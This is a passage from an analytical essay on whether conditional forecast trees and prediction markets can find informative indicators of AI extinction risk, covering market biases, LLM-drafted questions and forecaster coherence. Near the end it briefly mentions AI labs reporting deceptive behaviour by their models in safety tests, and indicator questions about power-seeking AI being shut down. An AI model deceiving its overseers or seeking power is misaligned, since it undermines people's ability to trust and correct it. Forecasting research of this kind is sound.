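The method does not work directly on a market on U, because a bet on extinction is worthless to the winner. Traders have no reason to pay for one, however high they think the risk is. Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* argues that speculative markets in general would not price in extinction because it destroys all assets and investors.

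Researchers could instead use unpaid forecasts, such as those in the Metaculus series that McCaslin and colleagues opened. The forecasts of U before and after an indicator resolves could replace the two prices. But the series has only four indicators, which is far too few for this kind of average. They also all concern the same U, so one surprising development could affect every score.

Low probabilities are also a problem. Dai and colleagues dropped periods in which the price stayed within 10 cents of zero or one dollar, which would exclude prices as low as the superforecasters' average P(U) of 0.25%. Kalshi, another exchange, does not allow prices below one cent. Near zero, a tiny movement can look important. If a price rose from one cent to two for no good reason, the divergence would be 7% of the maximum VOI at the starting price, more than the superforecasters' average score for their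 best question.

Low contract prices may also be a poor guide to probability. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, which suggests that buyers paid too much for unlikely outcomes. But when related contracts were grouped by event and each event was given equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. A researcher could not confidently correct low prices, because the direction of the error depends on how the trades are weighted.

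Prices are also less reliable long before a market closes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that Kalshi prices were close to the true frequencies in the last hour before closing, but more than a month before, they were too close to 50%. On average, an event priced at 70% that far ahead would happen about 75% of the time. This bias would make VOI look too low. With the same correction, a price movement from 50% to 60% becomes a movement from 50% to 63%, and the divergence rises from 0.029 to 0.050 bits.

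Traders' reactions to minor news can have the opposite effect. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied sports bets and options on the US stock market. They found that prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty could justify when the deadline was far off, and too little when it was near. CruxBench shows no sign of excess movement, since at random hours the average divergence was slightly below the average fall in entropy. But its periods last at most 30 days, and a market on an outcome in 2050 would spend decades far from its deadline, where Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction.

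Even a well-calibrated price can move for reasons unrelated to the indicator. Other news may arrive in the same 48 hours, and *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites experiments in which deliberate trades moved prices for some time. One interviewee in Ahart's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) warns that a market on a scientific risk may reflect short-term sentiment or the contract's wording. Prices can still be useful. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 68.2% of trading volume in Polymarket's 1,000 deepest markets was in well-calibrated ones. The random-hour baseline allows for ordinary noise, but not for unrelated news that breaks on the day a question resolves.

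The most promising use of CruxBench for extinction risk is therefore to test question writers on ordinary markets and then give the best ones the harder task of writing questions about extinction. This assumes that a writer who can pick the event that will matter most in a pop group's dispute next month can also pick the events that matter for AI by 2050, which nobody has shown. The benchmark also includes no questions written by people, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a language model would do better or worse than an expert in an interview.

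### How much work language models could save

Language models can already write and resolve forecasting questions in large numbers, whether or not they choose them well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short text, such as a news article or a forecast of a company's revenue. One model searches the web and proposes rough questions, and another adds exact definitions and a source that will settle the answer. Further models then check whether each question is worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. From 2,500 texts the system produced 14,073 drafts, of which 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

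The questions were mostly sound. An expert resolved 100 of them by hand and canceled three. From this, the researchers estimate that about 4% of the full set is unusable. The rate on Metaculus, where people write the questions, has been about 8%, which is just inside the estimate's uncertainty range. The automatic answers were wrong about 5% of the time. Expert forecasters who reviewed a different sample accepted 75% of the questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

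Resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, so resolving all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. For a conditional tree, a system of this kind could also save time on writing the questions, using interview notes like those of McCaslin and colleagues as starting texts. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a similar system that starts from research papers, which would suit a technical subject better than news.

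Questions about extinction would be a harder test, however. The questions in the study by Bosse and colleagues all resolved within three months, and many relied on existing official sources. A question for 2050 needs definitions that will still work after decades of change. The resolving models also struggled to establish that an obscure event had not happened, because a lack of search results proves little. They would have the same difficulty establishing whether an AI company had quietly shut down a dangerous system.

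Writing more questions does not make them more informative. Bosse and colleagues tried using a model's own subquestions to improve its forecasts. For each of 500 questions, the system wrote three to five subquestions, researched them and forecast their answers. With this material, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the forecaster also had extra research from two days later, so the improvement may not be due to the choice of subquestions. They have not yet tried conditional questions, which a tree would require.

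Making questions easy to produce would also shift the work to the forecasters who rate them. At 20 minutes per question, rating 1,499 questions would take each forecaster about 500 hours. One-minute ratings would take 25 hours, but in the earlier study they hardly predicted the careful ratings for questions resolving by 2030.

Language models could do the rating as well if they knew which questions their forecasts depended on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) suggests they may not. The researchers had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, then compared the forecasts to find factual questions on which they disagreed. They also asked the model to predict those questions in advance. When they grouped questions with the same meaning, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with the 39.2% expected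 if the questions had been shuffled between the lists at random. The two lists were largely about different things, both for the games and for 15 questions from Metaculus.

The predicted questions may still have been informative, since the study did not weight questions by VOI and mostly used small models. Even so, the result means that a model's account of what would change its forecast needs checking against the forecasts it actually makes. For now, the safer way to save labour is to let models draft and resolve the questions, while experts supply the ideas and make the conditional forecasts.

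## Whether conditional forecasts can be trusted

Leaving the conditional forecasts to experts is safer only if experts are good at making them. They would have to give forecasts that obey the rules of probability, change their minds in the way they predict, and be roughly right about the world. These abilities are separate, so an expert could give coherent forecasts, update exactly as predicted, and still be wrong about how dangerous the event is.

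### Coherent on the second attempt

McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. They usually committed the conjunction fallacy, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, by giving "U and c" a higher probability than U. The researchers do not say how often this happened, but they often found such forecasts hard too.

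The survey software multiplied each respondent's P(c) by their P(U|c) and asked them to revise their answers if the product was not below P(U). It asked only once per question. If a respondent's answers were still incoherent at the end of the survey, the researchers contacted them.

This check catches answers that imply a negative P(U|not c), but not answers that imply a value above 100%. For example, an expert who puts U at 60%, c at 90% and U given c at 50% would pass, although P(U|not c) would have to be 150%. A superforecaster with a P(U) below 1% could make this mistake only by giving c a chance above 99%.

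The check also can't show which number is wrong. Suppose a forecaster puts U at 1%, c at 30% and U given c at 5%. The product is 1.5%, so something has to change. Each of these revisions would satisfy the software:

| Revision | P(U) | P(c) | P(U given c) | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise P(U) | 2% | 30% | 5% | 9.0% |
| Lower P(c) | 1% | 10% | 5% | 9.3% |
| Lower P(U given c) | 1% | 30% | 2% | 3.5% |

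The question's score could therefore depend on which answer the forecaster happened to change. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) treats thinking about c as a way for experts to find out what they believe about U, which suggests that they should often change P(U). That makes more sense for an expert whose first forecast was a quick guess than for the superforecasters in the tree survey, who had already spent weeks debating U.

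The Forecasting Research Institute found that changing how a survey elicited small probabilities could shift the public's estimates of AI extinction risk by orders of magnitude. If people's estimates of U depend that much on the format, their conditional forecasts may too.

Such a shift would hardly change the ranking of questions if it changed every forecast of U by the same factor. Take someone who puts U at 1%, gives c a 10% chance, and would quadruple the forecast of U if c happened. For this person, the question of whether c will happen scores 5.6% of maximum VOI. If another format made all of this person's forecasts of U ten thousand times smaller, the score would fall only to 2.1%, and other questions' scores would shrink in about the same proportion.

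A format that affected only some of the answers would do more damage. Someone might give U a one-in-a-million chance but put U given c at 1%, because 1% feels small. The resulting relative risk of 10,000 would come mostly from a habit of rounding. The coherence check would catch this unless c was also very unlikely.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

The links in a tree need not be causal, so a conditional forecast does not predict what would happen if someone deliberately caused or prevented c. Metaculus (2023) tells people who write conditional questions that one event may cause the other, or that a third factor may cause both.

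The superforecasters' relative risk of 0.8 for the absence of aligned AGI in 2070, which may reflect the chance that nobody has built AGI at all, shows why this matters. The following invented forecast produces the same number:

| Situation in 2070 | Chance | Risk of U | Extinctions in 100,000 futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 40% | 0.05% | 20 |
| AGI, but none of it aligned | 10% | 0.8% | 80 |
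| Aligned AGI | 50% | 0.3% | 150 |

There are 250 extinctions in total, so P(U) is 0.25%. The top two rows are the futures without aligned AGI. They contain 100 extinctions in 50,000 futures, or 0.2%, which is 0.8 times the overall risk. Learning that aligned AGI does not exist would therefore be good news for this forecaster. (The risk in the last row is not zero because other, unaligned systems might exist too.)

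Suppose that better alignment research moved all the futures in the middle row to the last one. Their risk would fall from 0.8% to 0.3%, extinctions in those futures would fall from 80 to 30, and the overall risk would drop to 0.20%. If people instead built aligned AGI in the futures that would otherwise have had no AGI, extinctions in those futures would rise from 20 to 120 and the overall risk would rise to 0.35%. Both policies prevent c, but the first lowers the risk of extinction and the second raises it. A government can't tell from the conditional forecast of 0.2% which kind of policy it is considering.

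The question about power-seeking AI shows even more clearly why indicators should not be treated as targets. Both groups would, on average, raise their forecasts of extinction if developers shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. A government could prevent this by banning such shutdowns, but the ban would presumably make everyone less safe.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask experts and skilled forecasters at a later stage which policies would most reduce the risk and what they would cost. The wording of those questions will also matter, because a forecaster who hears only that governments have adopted a strict AI law may infer that something alarming happened first. To isolate the law's effect, the institute would have to ask forecasters to compare two worlds that were alike until the law passed in one of them.

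### Whether people will update as they predict

Someone who says that c would raise their forecast from 1% to 4% is predicting their own behaviour, and they could be wrong. To test such predictions directly, McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants for new forecasts of U once the 2030 questions have resolved, and comparing these with the forecasts implied by their trees.

This study would be useful but noisy. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the scenario survey roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction, although none of the tree's questions had reached its deadline. The changes researchers hope to detect may be much smaller. If a forecaster gives c a 20% chance and would double their forecast if c happened, they should lower their forecast by only a quarter if c does not happen. Over seven years, other news could easily hide a change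 of that size.

Several questions will also resolve together at the end of 2030, and a researcher can't simply multiply their separate effects. The scenario survey could help with two of them, about AI keeping people from voting or using their money and about pathogens. The other two questions in the survey run until 2050, so the 2030 answers will leave four of the original 16 scenarios open. A researcher could average each person's forecasts in those four scenarios, weighted by the probabilities that person gave, and compare the result with that person's new forecast.

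Even then, a mismatch would not prove that any forecaster had predicted their own reaction badly. In 2023, forecasters had to consider every way in which a question might resolve yes, but by 2030 they will know which of those ways occurred. For example, a question could resolve yes because AI restricted access to a legal website in one country or because AI kept millions of people from voting, and the first might reasonably lead to a much smaller update. These surprises should roughly cancel out with enough people and questions, but they may not with only eight superforecasters and a handful of related questions.

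Researchers could test conditional forecasts more quickly on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute has already run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, although McCaslin and colleagues leave a comparison with the AI results to future work. In a baseball game, the early events and the final result are known within hours, so researchers could repeat the test many times. They could also interview people again immediately after each early event, before other news changed their minds. Success at baseball would show that people can predict their own updates in a familiar setting with plenty of feedback, but it would be weaker evidence that they can do so for extinction, which is unfamiliar and gives them little feedback.

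### Accuracy over decades

Most studies of forecasting accuracy cover periods of up to two years. McCaslin and colleagues cite a Good Judgment forecasting competition in which the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast made in July 2023 about the year 2100 covers a period about 130 times as long.

The best long-range evidence they cite is a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues of slow-moving developments in world politics. On some types of question, experts' 25-year forecasts were still better than simple extrapolation from base rates, though much less accurate than their forecasts over the first two years. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that knowledge of a subject can still improve forecasts decades ahead. But human extinction caused by AI has no history from which to calculate a base rate, unlike the political developments in the study. The study's 25-year horizon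 is also about fifty years shorter than that of a forecast to 2100.

Accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions was unrelated to forecasters' views about long-run risk, so those results do not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's later follow-up found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. They may also have underestimated its dangers, but that depends on how AI's abilities affect its dangers, which is the kind of relationship a conditional forecast is supposed to measure.

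A strong record on ordinary questions does not test those links either. In an example from Metaculus, forecasters put the chance that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion in value by 2025 at 56% if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. Suppose they also gave Bing an even chance of reaching 5%. Their overall forecast for Alphabet would then be 50%. Someone who gave Bing the same chance but had the link backwards, with 44% if Bing reached 5% and 56% if it did not, would also say 50% for Alphabet. Both sets of forecasts would get the same scores on the separate questions about Bing and Alphabet, whatever happened.

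McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. The superforecasters' track record therefore supports their forecast trees less strongly than it supports their ordinary forecasts.

Molly suggests that conditional questions might help experts in particular. On this view, good forecasters often beat experts because they are better at turning what they know into numbers, even though they know less. Farmers, for example, understand agriculture better than traders do but don't seem to be better at trading crop futures. Asking experts about one link at a time might help them express knowledge that a single overall forecast would hide.

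But Molly also puts new technologies in the least predictable category, because experts disagree about the basic mechanisms as well as the probabilities. Conditional questions can reveal such a disagreement without showing who is right. If two experts expect opposite effects from an event, at least one of them is badly wrong, even if both have explained their reasoning clearly.

### Why some branches never receive a score

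Each conditional pair on Metaculus consists of a "parent" question and a "child" question. People forecast the child twice, assuming a different answer to the parent each time. In the tree series, the parent is an indicator question and the child is U.

Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happens. If Bing had missed its target and Alphabet's value had then fallen below $1 trillion, the site would have scored the 44% forecast as an ordinary prediction that came true. The 56% forecast, which assumed that Bing succeeded, would have received no score because there would have been no result to compare it with.

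One of the pairs Metaculus announced in 2023 was about whether the Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt. There was no default, so nobody can check how accurate those forecasts were. Forecasters who want a high score therefore have little reason to work hard on an unlikely branch. The superforecaster who gave the top 2030 question its high value-of-information score forecast a 10% chance of extinction if the event happened, but thought the event had only a 0.5% chance. They could therefore expect the extinction forecast to be scored only one time in 200.

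Researchers can still test conditional forecasts in bulk by scoring those whose conditions occurred. But most of those conditions will be events that people thought fairly likely, while some of the highest-scoring questions in the trees depend on events that a forecaster thought very unlikely. To score 100 forecasts conditional on events with a 0.5% chance, researchers would need about 20,000 questions, and the child questions would have to resolve much sooner than 2100.

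Metaculus later allowed child questions to have dates or quantities as answers, which makes some better questions possible, although the parent must still have a yes-or-no answer. Researchers could ask how many people AI accidents will kill by 2035, depending on whether a certain warning sign appears by 2028. That would give them some feedback within a decade on the link between the warning sign and those deaths, though not on extinction itself.

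Prediction markets usually handle the problem by cancelling bets on a branch that does not happen and returning the money. A conditional market on Manifold lists bets on U under eight different conditions. In May 2026 it had attracted only two traders. These were its prices:

| Indicator question | U if yes | U if no |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 34% | 8% |
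| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 45% | 13% |
| The response to an AI catastrophe is inadequate | 66% | 4% |

These prices are almost impossible to reconcile. P(U) is a weighted average of the forecasts for yes and no, so it must lie between them. That range is 13% to 45% in the row on power-seeking and 5% to 13% in the row on revenue. Both can be right only if P(U) is exactly 13%, which would mean that revenue was certain to keep doubling and that developers were certain never to shut down a power-seeking AI. In a busy market, someone could profit by correcting such a mismatch, but with only two traders, neither has much reason to correct it.

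The last row doesn't determine P(U), because both of its branches assume that an AI catastrophe has occurred, and there is no price for U if no catastrophe happens.

### The tree questions at the end of 2026

The public has also forecast the tree's questions separately. The user lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question on Metaculus as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* The indicators on Metaculus include *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (Metaculus, 2024) and a question on shutting down a power-seeking AI. Manifold has markets on administrative disempowerment, deep learning revenue and power-seeking behaviour. The table compares the public's forecasts with the averages from the original survey.

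| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (U) | 0.25% | 16.8% | 2% (October 2025) | – |
| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money (CX30) | 16% | 37% | 7.9% (January 2025) | 34% (December 2025) |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (VL30) | 33% | 17% | 40% (August 2025) | 25% (April 2025) |
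| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (ZA50) | 38% | 54% | 70% (October 2024) | 66% (May 2025) |

These forecasts come from very small crowds. The Metaculus figure for U had 76 forecasters, but the site's other figures had between 12 and 29, and none of the Manifold markets had more than eight traders. The 2% for U also doesn't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In January 2025, the same Metaculus question had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. At least half the forecasters were therefore at or below about 1%, and the others must have averaged roughly 37% or more.

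The fourth indicator, about an AI catastrophe, changed when it moved to the public sites. The original question, CX50, covers both the deaths and the weak response. The Metaculus version (2024) assumes the deaths have happened and covers only the response. Its forecast rose from 69% in December 2024 to 80% in October 2025. These forecasts can't be compared with the superforecasters' 6% for CX50, which also includes the chance of a catastrophe.

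One of the interview questions, NG26, is due to resolve at the end of December 2026. It requires at least two of three things:

- at least three review articles generated solely by AI have appeared in journals in the top half by impact factor;
- at least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use;
- in a survey of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering papers, more than 70% agree that they could not do their current research without AI.

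AI now writes so much commercial software that the second condition is probably met, although people could argue about "solely". The third depends on someone running the survey. Journals generally do not accept AI systems as authors, so an article that met the first condition might not be labelled as AI-written. NG26 could therefore resolve no even though AI has done most of what the interviewee had in mind, which was helping to develop AI and expand its own capabilities. NG26 did not reach the main survey, so researchers could use it to test, at most, the superforecasters' one-minute forecasts.

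The revenue question, VL30, has a similar problem with measurement. It does not define deep learning revenue, and a yes requires only one of four research firms to report that this revenue is doubling every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. The answer may therefore depend on what each firm counts as deep learning as well as on how fast AI is growing. MarketsandMarkets' *Deep Learning Market Size, Share & Growth (2025-2035)* (2026) forecasts growth of only 31.7% a year, but MarketsandMarkets is not one of the four firms.

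The question about deceptive AI, ZD30, has arguably resolved already. McCaslin and colleagues summarise it as a finding of deception after a costly incident, but under the full criteria it is enough for a leading laboratory to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if no costly incident occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports of deceptive behaviour by their own models in safety tests. A strict reader might accept those reports, but someone who had imagined a costly real-world failure probably would not.

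If researchers accept that ZD30 has resolved yes, they can begin the re-survey before 2030. In 2023, the superforecasters said that a yes would multiply their forecasts of extinction by 3.2 on average, and the experts said 1.1. The researchers could ask both groups whether they think the event has happened, and whether it changed their forecasts of extinction.

Several of the popular platform questions depend on a formal test or announcement as well as on what AI can do. One requires the Long Now Foundation to declare a winner in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, after a Turing test with 24 hours of interviews. Another, about AI matching graduate students in a two-hour exam, resolves as "ambiguous" if nobody holds the exam. The VOI formula doesn't account for that outcome, because it includes only yes and no resolutions.

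The platform question with the highest score is whether OpenAI will solve the core problems of aligning superintelligent AI by 30 June 2027. That is the earliest deadline of any question for which the superforecasters made careful conditional forecasts. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that goal, so the answer seems likely to be no, which would probably change few people's forecasts of extinction.

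Public forecasts of U do not yet show whether people update as the trees predict. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast for VL30 moved by 21 percentage points in one week. Given Manifold's conditional prices for U of 13% and 5%, a change of that size should move P(U) by about 1.7 points. The Metaculus forecast of U was 1% in January 2025 and 2% in October, but the site rounds it to a whole percentage point, and the number of forecasters rose from 44 to 76 over that period. The change could reflect news about AI or just the new forecasters. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the same forecasters on both questions.
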